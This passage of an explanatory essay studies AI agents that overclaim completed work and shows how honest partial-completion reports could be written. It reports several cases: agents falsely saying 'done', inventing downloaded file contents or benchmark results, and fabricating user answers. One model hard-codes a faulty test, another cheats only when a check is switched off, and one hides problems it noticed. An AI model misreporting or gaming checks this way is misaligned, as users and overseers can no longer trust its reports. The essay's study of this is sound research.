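| Drop the required answer format | 87.5 → 47.5 | 95.0 → 72.5 | 87.5 → 52.5 |
| Drop the task that follows the download | 90.0 → 70.0 | 90.0 → 76.3 | 62.5 → 60.0 |
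| Drop hints about the file's content | 90.0 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 88.8 | 62.5 → 70.0 |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8 → 25.0 | 83.3 → 50.0 | 77.5 → 30.0 |

An agent that has to choose between four options or return a single number has nowhere to write that a file wouldn't open. Developers often impose such answer formats to make agents more reliable.

The models admitted a failed download somewhat more often when there was no follow-up task, perhaps because they had no later success to report instead. But the share of runs with an invented file stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek and rose by 5 or 6 points for the other two models.

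Adding one sentence that told the agent to report problems helped a great deal, but a quarter to a half of the reports were still deceptive.

### How often it happens in ordinary work

These rates come from jobs that researchers had sabotaged. In 2026, another group looked for overclaiming in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public collection and from their own work. They asked whether someone who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete, or better verified, than the session showed. They counted a claim only if the agent could easily have given the accurate picture.

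A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session. It listed the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass", and looked for evidence for each. A claim failed if the record contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never run or seen. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, so "Let me know if you hit any issues" didn't excuse a test that nobody ran.

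The researchers refined these rules by reading flagged cases from 100 random sessions and comparing the judge's verdicts with their own hand labels on a small set. For each case the judge rated severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether to uphold the verdict.

Severe overclaiming appeared in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one such case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. After each one, the agent recorded a specific decision as the user's, and it saved the list for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, not counted as severe, the agent listed a new menu link as "verified" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

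The 1.8% is a share of all real sessions, most of which probably contain no failure to hide, so it isn't directly comparable to the averages of 54% to 76% from the sabotaged tasks. If one session in ten ended with something important unfinished, 1.8% of all sessions would be 18% of the unfinished ones. The real figure could be higher than 1.8%, because the judge treated unclear cases as not severe and the researchers found omissions harder to detect than false statements. The researchers also warn against comparing models, since people used different models for different work.

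### What developers report

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that in early testing, Codex, the company's coding agent, often claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then trained it in environments with missing files and other surprises, penalizing results that didn't match its actions and rewarding it for acknowledging what was missing or uncertain. On synthetic tests, the share of cases in which it correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%.

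A year later, Nolan (2026) retold this in a *Fortune* article, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, writing that Codex would "sometimes" make such claims. OpenAI had said "often", though only about early testing, so the article makes the original problem sound rarer than it was. It also leaves out the later training and its result, which makes the remaining problem sound worse than it is.

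An improvement of that size changes what a user can conclude from "done". Suppose an agent completes 70% of its jobs and always reports those as complete. If it admits 15% of its failures, it also says "done" on 85% of the other 30%. The chance that a job reported as done really is done is then:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 73%

That is barely higher than the 70% the user would have assumed without a report. If the agent admits 85% of its failures, the figure rises to 94%.

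Newer models also do better than their predecessors on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims about completed actions, checks and work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the model needed to search the web but the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its own products, so the rates in normal use should be lower. The ratios also don't show how common the problem still is, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

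Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task.

The trend on these tests is clearly downward, but developers can train models on failures similar to those they test. Evidence from everyday use is less reassuring. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings from 886 sessions in which its staff worked with Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The recurring faults included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic also notes a weakness in Fable 5.1, which complies more often than recent Claude models with instructions to make deliberately false statements if it judges the harm to be low.

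### Why agents overclaim

#### Training that rewards only finished work

If training rewards only finished work, an honest "I couldn't send the email" scores the same as doing nothing, while a false "done" sometimes gets full credit. The Codex result fits this explanation, since such admissions became far more common once OpenAI rewarded them.

A 2026 experiment tested whether DeepSeek v4 Pro behaves differently when it believes partial success counts. The model had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the function to reject 7. The model could read the scoring script. In one version, the score was the share of tests passed, so a correct function earned 5/6. In the other, anything short of six passes earned zero. The model wrote a special case to satisfy the faulty test more than ten times as often when the score was all or nothing.

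The amount of partial credit made little difference, so the model doesn't seem to have been simply weighing points. The model also cheated less when it could ask the user a question, with the rate falling from 12.2% to 0.4%. This experiment is indirect evidence about why agents misreport, because it measured cheating in the work rather than false statements about it, and changed the score the model expected rather than its training.

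#### Imitation of confident reports

Another explanation is that models have learned what a good report looks like and produce one regardless of what happened. People usually write "all tests pass" after the tests have passed, and graders tend to prefer answers that sound complete. Guo and colleagues add that an error often reaches the agent as one short line of text with no penalty attached, so the agent may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on.

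The same 2026 experiments give this some support. In one, DeepSeek had to cut a chart's display time to under 150 milliseconds, but the timing tool was unreliable. When the researchers reran the end of one session 100 times, 38 of the reports gave a benchmark result that the model had never obtained. Its written reasoning contained no plan to mislead anyone. Before many such reports, models wrote little more than a note to summarize the work. That looks like habit, though written reasoning may omit some of the causes of a model's behavior.

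Habit can't explain all overclaiming, because some of it depends on whether anyone will notice. In another session, DeepSeek met the time limit by spoiling the chart's appearance, and submitted the chart after noting that the automatic test for appearance was switched off. When the researchers returned to a point just before that decision and told the model that the test was back on, it no longer submitted the spoiled chart. A similar message saying that the test was still off had little effect, so the model was responding to the chance of detection. This kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of 77 sessions.

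#### Losing track in a long job

An agent may also forget what it has done. Nolan relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user asked Claude Code to review 80 files. Claude Code said it had reviewed all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Over a long session, an agent could lose count, or mistake a plan to open a file for a record of having opened it.

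If forgetting were the main cause, agents should report finished files as unfinished about as often as the reverse, and giving them a list of the files they had opened should correct most errors. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain the cases of the broken search tool and the failed downloads, where the job was short and the error message recent. Without the trajectory, nobody can tell which explanation fits the 80 files. Nolan also quotes an Amazon scientist, Aditya Singhal, who blames pressure to keep answers short and cheap, which can lead models to do less than users asked. That would explain why the agent stopped at 11 files, but not why it reported 80.

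### How much poor estimates can explain

An honest agent can give a false report because it poorly estimated the chance that every part succeeded. In the earlier misreading example, the agent's inflated estimates implied an 86% chance that the whole job succeeded, but the true chance was 72%. If it says "done" whenever its estimate is above 80%, it will say "done" every time and be wrong in 28% of jobs. Agents often overestimate their own success by much more than this. With better estimates, they would say "probably done" in many of these cases.

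An agent that falsely claims to have checked its work can make the user overconfident in the result. Suppose the agent removes duplicates correctly 90% of the time and doesn't look at the result. "The duplicates are probably gone" is then a fair report, but "I checked that the duplicates are gone" is false even when they are gone. If a real check would catch 80% of failures and never reject good work, passing it would raise the chance of success to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 98%. A user who believes the claim will be 98% confident in a result that has a 90% chance of being correct.

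Poor estimates can't explain a report that leaves out a known failure. If the agent has read that the server rejected the email and hasn't sent it again, the probability that this part is done is about zero, and so is the probability that the whole job is done. Even if the agent makes a mistake in combining its estimates for the other four parts, it can't reasonably conclude that everything is done.

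One experiment measured the gap between what a model concluded and what it said. After GPT-OSS-120B had dodged a requirement to fix errors in some code, the researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. The model acknowledged a problem in its private reasoning in 92% of cases but in its answer in only 33%, so at least 59% of its answers left out a problem it had noticed. In a number-guessing task where the model had looked up the answer, the rates were 62% in its reasoning and 15% in its answers, and better calibration would not have closed the gap in either task.

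Poor estimates also explain few of the severe cases in the 8,600 real sessions, because the researchers excluded claims that the agent seemed to have some reason to believe. The 1.8% figure therefore mostly reflects invented results and omitted failures, and is a poor guide to how often agents are honestly wrong.

It isn't always clear whether a report is misleading or just based on a bad estimate. In the session with the unreliable timer, DeepSeek never recorded a typical time below 150 milliseconds. It timed one part of the program at 129, guessed 20 for the rest, and concluded that the total was 149. With the spoiled chart, a message that the automatic test was back on had made it hold back. Here it submitted the work in 55 of 57 reruns with that message, compared with 73 of 96 without it, and reasoned that the test would settle the matter. The model seems to have treated its estimate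 as accurate, or at least to have accepted having it tested. But the estimate was just under the limit, and when the researchers made the timer unreliable on purpose, unjustified submissions became more than ten times as common. A tendency to favor finishing may therefore have shaped the estimate.

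## What a report of partial completion should contain

The agent has finished the sales chart, but the mail server rejected the email. The user could send the chart by hand, ask the agent to try again, check the totals first, or tell the team to wait. To choose, the user needs to know what went wrong and how far to trust the chart. As Guo and colleagues point out, the user can't see what the agent did along the way, so they can only judge whether the job is done from the final report.

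### What the reader needs to know about each part

Each sub-goal ends in one of four states, and each state calls for something different from the reader:

| Status | What the reader can do |
|---|---|
| Done and checked | Rely on it, if the check was a good one |
| Done but unchecked | Check it, or accept the risk |
| Attempted and failed | Fix the cause, and look for anything the attempt left behind |
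| Not attempted | Do it, or ask the agent to do it |

The last two need separate labels because a failed attempt can change things. If the mail server delivered the chart to three of eight people before it stopped, sending it again to all eight will give those three a second copy. If the server never replied, the agent doesn't know whether the email went out and should say so, because both "sent" and "failed" would be guesses.

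The report should also give the evidence for each status. For example, "No order number appears twice" is more useful than "Duplicates removed and checked" because it shows how the agent defined a duplicate. A user who knows that one order can fill several rows will then see that the agent has deleted real sales. The agent's own check couldn't have caught this because it relied on the same wrong definition.

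When one part fails, the agent should also report the failure under the parts that depend on it. If it couldn't remove the duplicates from a table, it shouldn't mark the totals "done and checked" just because the sums add up. It should note beside the totals that the table they come from still contains duplicates.

The report should then list side effects, including those of the parts that succeeded. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives examples such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions. In the sales job, these might be two new files and an unsent draft. Side effects matter most when the user plans to start again, because a second run could pick up the half-cleaned table from the first.

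### One probability for the whole

When an agent reports its confidence in each part of a job, it should also give a figure for the whole. If five parts are each marked 90% and are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong, and few readers will work that out for themselves.

If the agent verifies two of the five parts beyond doubt and fixes any errors it finds, the probability that all five are right rises from 0.59 to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The imperfect check described earlier leaves a part that passes about 98% likely to be right, so if two parts pass, the probability rises to about 0.70, which is most of the same gain. If a check takes only a few seconds, the agent should run it rather than just report that the part is unchecked.

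The probability also has to refer to the part of the job the user is about to rely on. Once the email has failed, that means the chance that the chart correctly shows last year's sales. The chance that the whole job is done is now zero, and reporting it wouldn't help the user decide whether to trust the chart.

Finally, the agent should name any assumption that could make several parts wrong if it is false. Line-by-line checks often miss these. Suppose the agent exports the calendar year and confirms that the row count matches the database for those dates. The check will pass even if the user meant the financial year, and so will every later check on the same table. The user can say which year they meant in a few seconds, but only if the report states the assumption.

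### A poor report and a good one

Here is a poor report on the sales job:

> I exported last year's sales, removed the duplicates, calculated the monthly totals and created the chart. I also worked on emailing it to the team. Each step is probably correct, but you're welcome to double-check!

Arguably nothing in it is false, since the agent did work on the email. But most readers will conclude that the team has the chart, and they won't know from the invitation to double-check where to look.

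A better report puts the failure first:

> The team hasn't received the chart, because the mail server rejected it as too large. The chart is ready for you to send, and there's about a three in four chance that it's right. I took "last year" to mean January to December 2025. If you meant the financial year, the totals and the chart are wrong. I didn't change the original table. I added two files to the sales folder, one with the cleaned table and one with the rows I removed, and left an unsent draft in your mailbox.

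The details follow, for anyone who wants them:

| Part | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Done and checked | 48,210 rows, the same as the database has for those dates |
| Duplicates | Done and checked | Removed 312 rows with a repeated order number; none remain |
| Totals | Done but unchecked | No access to the finance ledger to compare them with |
| Chart | Done but unchecked | No way to view the finished image |
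| Email | Attempted and failed | The server's limit is 10 MB and the file is 14 MB |

The "three in four" comes from a short calculation. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the agent has read "last year" correctly. If it has, the two checked parts are right, and each unchecked part has an independent 90% chance of being right:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77

If the user confirms the calendar year, the figure rises to 81%. If someone also checks the totals against the ledger and they match, it rises to 90%. The report lists both steps for the user, which the poor report fails to do.

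### What partial work is worth

The value of a result depends on what the user wanted from it. Suppose each of the five parts has a 90% chance of success. If each part is worth a fifth of the job on its own, the expected value is 5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9 of the full value. If the parts are worth nothing unless all five succeed, and their chances of success are independent, the expected value is only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

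That difference can decide whether to use the agent. If running and supervising it costs 0.7 of what the finished job is worth, the first user gains by using it and the second loses. Many users fall in between. If a colleague can use the exported table even when the rest fails, the export might be worth 0.3 by itself, and completing the job might add another 0.7. The expected value is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.59 ≈ 0.68, slightly less than the cost.

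Dependence between the parts changes the second user's 0.59 but not the first user's 0.9. An agent seldom knows which kind of user it is working for, which is a good reason to report both the status of each part and the probability that the whole instruction was completed.

Some partial results are worth less than nothing. If the team receives a wrong chart, it may order the wrong stock. Let a right chart be worth 1, no chart 0, and a wrong chart −L. If p is the chance that the chart is right, sending it is better than holding it back when:

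p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a wrong chart does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so that L = 3. The agent should then send the chart only if p is above 75%. With four independent parts at 90% each, p is about 66%, so the agent should hold the chart back. After perfect checks on two of the parts, p is 81%, and it should send the chart.

### When to ask, deliver or undo

An agent that can't finish, or isn't sure it should, can stop and ask, hand over what it has, or undo what it did.

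Asking makes sense when the answer could change the result and the next step is hard to reverse. With L = 3 and the 77% chart from the good report, sending has an expected value of 0.77 − 3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.08. If the agent first asks which year the user meant, and redoes the work if necessary, p rises to 81% and the expected value to 0.24. Asking therefore adds about 0.16 of the value of a right chart. That easily justifies a one-line message, but perhaps not delaying the chart until after the meeting where the user needed it.

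Questions can do harm beyond delaying the work. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI warns that making users confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. It suggests stating minor assumptions, so the user can correct them, instead of asking about them. An agent might reasonably pick the chart's colors without asking but ask about the year.

Delivering part of the work makes sense if someone can use it or take it over. If an agent finishes a chart but fails to email it, the user can send it in a minute. An agent that sends corrected figures to only half the team makes things worse, because two groups now have different numbers. It should try to finish, and if it can't, it should tell the user who has which version.

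Undoing makes sense when the half-finished state is worse than both the start and the finish. For example, if the agent replaced a shared sales table with its cleaned version and then found that the cleaning had deleted real purchases, it should restore the original. But if only the email failed, deleting the cleaned table and the chart would discard usable work. Undoing can also go wrong. If colleagues have added rows to the shared table since the agent replaced it, restoring the old copy will erase them. The report should therefore list what the agent undid, how it confirmed the result, and what it couldn't reverse.

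Most of this depends on decisions made before anything fails. The 2025 Model Spec recommends backing up before an irreversible step, trying a dry run, and recording each action along with how to reverse it. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any that matter. The sales agent could put the removed rows in a separate file, as it did in the good report, so that any rows wrongly removed as duplicates could be restored in minutes.

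### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In the sales job, that would cover both the rejected email and the unchecked totals.

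According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version of the Model Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible. These are aims, and the article quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Under the 2025 version, a model that couldn't complete a task within the limits the user had agreed to had to notify the user and seek approval before going further. So an agent whose attachment is too large should not upload the sales figures to a public file-sharing site and email a link, even though that would complete the job. That version also counted it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that wrote the poor report knowing how it would come across would break this rule, even though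 the report contains no false statements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. But the rule that models should control and communicate side effects has moved from root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

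Another rule that remains at root level requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test or simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the wording mentions side effects rather than all effects. The rule matters for reporting because an agent that suspects a test might otherwise treat an email it sent as imaginary and leave it off the list.

In its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic writes that if Claude decides to help with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". Anthropic contrasts this with sandbagging, which means deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the model's best. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this a good rule for people too.

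A report of partial completion should distinguish the parts an agent declined to do from those it couldn't do. Suppose the sales table contains customers' home addresses and the agent declines to email it outside the company. It can still deliver the chart, but it should state that it chose not to send the table. If it writes only "not attempted", the user may assume a technical fault and ask again.

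### Rewards for honest reports

Training can undermine accurate reporting. If it rewards only finished work and the grader trusts the report, an agent with unfinished work gets more reward for claiming to be done than for telling the truth. If the grader tests the result and ignores the report, a false claim doesn't change the reward, so the agent still has no reason to report accurately.

Checking claims helps if honesty earns something or lying costs something. Let an accepted job earn 1, and let c be the chance that the grader catches a false "done", k the penalty when it does, and a the reward for admitting the failure. A false claim earns (1 − c) − ck on average, so admitting the failure pays better when:

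c > (1 − a) / (1 + k)

With no penalty for false claims and no credit for honesty, the grader would have to catch more than 100% of false claims, which is impossible. With a penalty of 1, it has to catch more than half. If an honest admission also earns 0.5, catching more than a quarter is enough. The credit has to stay well below the reward for finishing, or the agent will gain little by doing the work. OpenAI's training of Codex, described earlier, used both a penalty and credit for honesty.

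These rewards suit an agent that knows it has failed. An agent that is unsure needs a reason to state its real confidence, and a proper scoring rule provides one. Under such a rule, the agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The Brier score is one example. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, its expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

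The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the second is zero only when q = p. If the sales job has a 59% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.37 for stating 0.95 and 0.24 for stating 0.59, a difference of 0.36² ≈ 0.13.

If the Brier score is used alone, an agent can get a perfect score by doing no work and stating a 0% chance of success. One remedy is to give 1 point for success and subtract the Brier loss. An agent that states its true chance of success p then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its score rises with its chance of success. At 59%, it averages 0.35 by stating 0.59 and 0.22 by stating 0.95.

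Some proper scoring rules leave the loophole open, rewarding honesty about the outcome while discouraging the work. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q after a success and −ln(1 − q) after a failure. At a 59% chance of success, an honest agent loses 0.68 on average, which is more than the 0.59 it expects to earn for succeeding. It would score better by failing on purpose and stating 0%. A developer could prevent this by giving success more weight.

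Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues that builds rewards for calibration into reinforcement learning. With a single reward for the whole job, an agent could state an accurate 59% confidence and still write "checked" beside totals it never looked at. To discourage that, the grader has to compare each line of the report with the trajectory.

A rough ranking of outcomes is also too little to train on. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when to hedge. Two sets of rewards that both fit it lead to opposite reports on a job with a 59% chance of success:

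| | Mild penalty for a confident error | Heavy penalty for a confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −0.6 | −2 |
| Expected reward for "done" | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| Expected reward for "probably done" | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Under the mild penalty, the agent should say "done" about a job that fails 41% of the time. Under the heavy penalty, it should hedge unless its chance of success is above about 88%.

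### Will anyone read it?

A busy user may skip a report with five statuses, five pieces of evidence and a list of side effects because of its length. Any warning in the report then fails to protect the user, and it may leave them worse off if the agent's developer later treats it as proof that they knew what it said.

The order of a report matters more than its length. The 2025 Model Spec recommended putting the key points first and offering a detailed audit trail on request. Someone who reads only the first two sentences of the good report above still knows that the team has no chart and that there is a one in four chance of an error. If 37 parts of a 40-part job are done and checked, the agent can open by saying so in one sentence and then describe the other three.

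The warnings must also be selective. If every report ends with "please double-check", readers rightly learn to ignore it, because it doesn't distinguish a risky job from a safe one. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line. The model delivers the poem and adds one sentence suggesting that the user check the syllable counts.

These are arguments about how people ought to react, and users may behave differently. A good test would give two groups the same jobs, with poor reports for one group and good reports for the other, and count how many wrong charts each group passes on. Asking people which report they prefer would be a weaker test, because "all done" is pleasant to read even when it is false.

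### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The 77% in the good report came partly from a guess that the agent had a 95% chance of reading "last year" correctly, but a reader could mistake it for a measurement. The 2025 Model Spec told models to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" rather than percentages, unless the user or developer asked for percentages.

The objection is stronger when the number comes straight from the model. Kaddour and colleagues pooled forecasts from three models and several ways of asking. The forecasts gave at least a 70% chance of success to coding tasks that failed 62% of the time, but gave less than 30% to tasks that succeeded only 11% of the time. Suppose a company accepts any patch the model rates at 70% or more and sends the rest to a human reviewer. If the model did an ordinary review, the company would accept 72% of the bad patches without human review.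 Telling the model to look for bugs would cut that to 45%.

Other simple corrections helped less. Taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work reduced the expected calibration error to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, slightly worse than asking for bugs. Using a different company's model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts were too high in every pairing. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

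Expressing confidence in words has the same problem. "Probably right" from an overconfident model is as misleading as "77%", and vaguer, because one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 90%. If a wrong chart does the user three times as much harm as a right one does good, those two readings lead to opposite decisions.

Rounding 77% to "about three in four" meets most of the objection, because nobody will mistake the rounded figure for a measurement. Rounding also adds very little to the expected loss. By the Brier formula, stating a figure that is 5 points off adds only 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0.13 for stating 95% when the truth is 59%.

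A record of past jobs is better still. "Of the last 20 charts like this one, 15 were right" gives the same 75% but also shows that it comes from only 20 jobs. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true rate could easily be 65% or 85%. A user who sees the count can judge that uncertainty and whether the 20 jobs were similar to this one.
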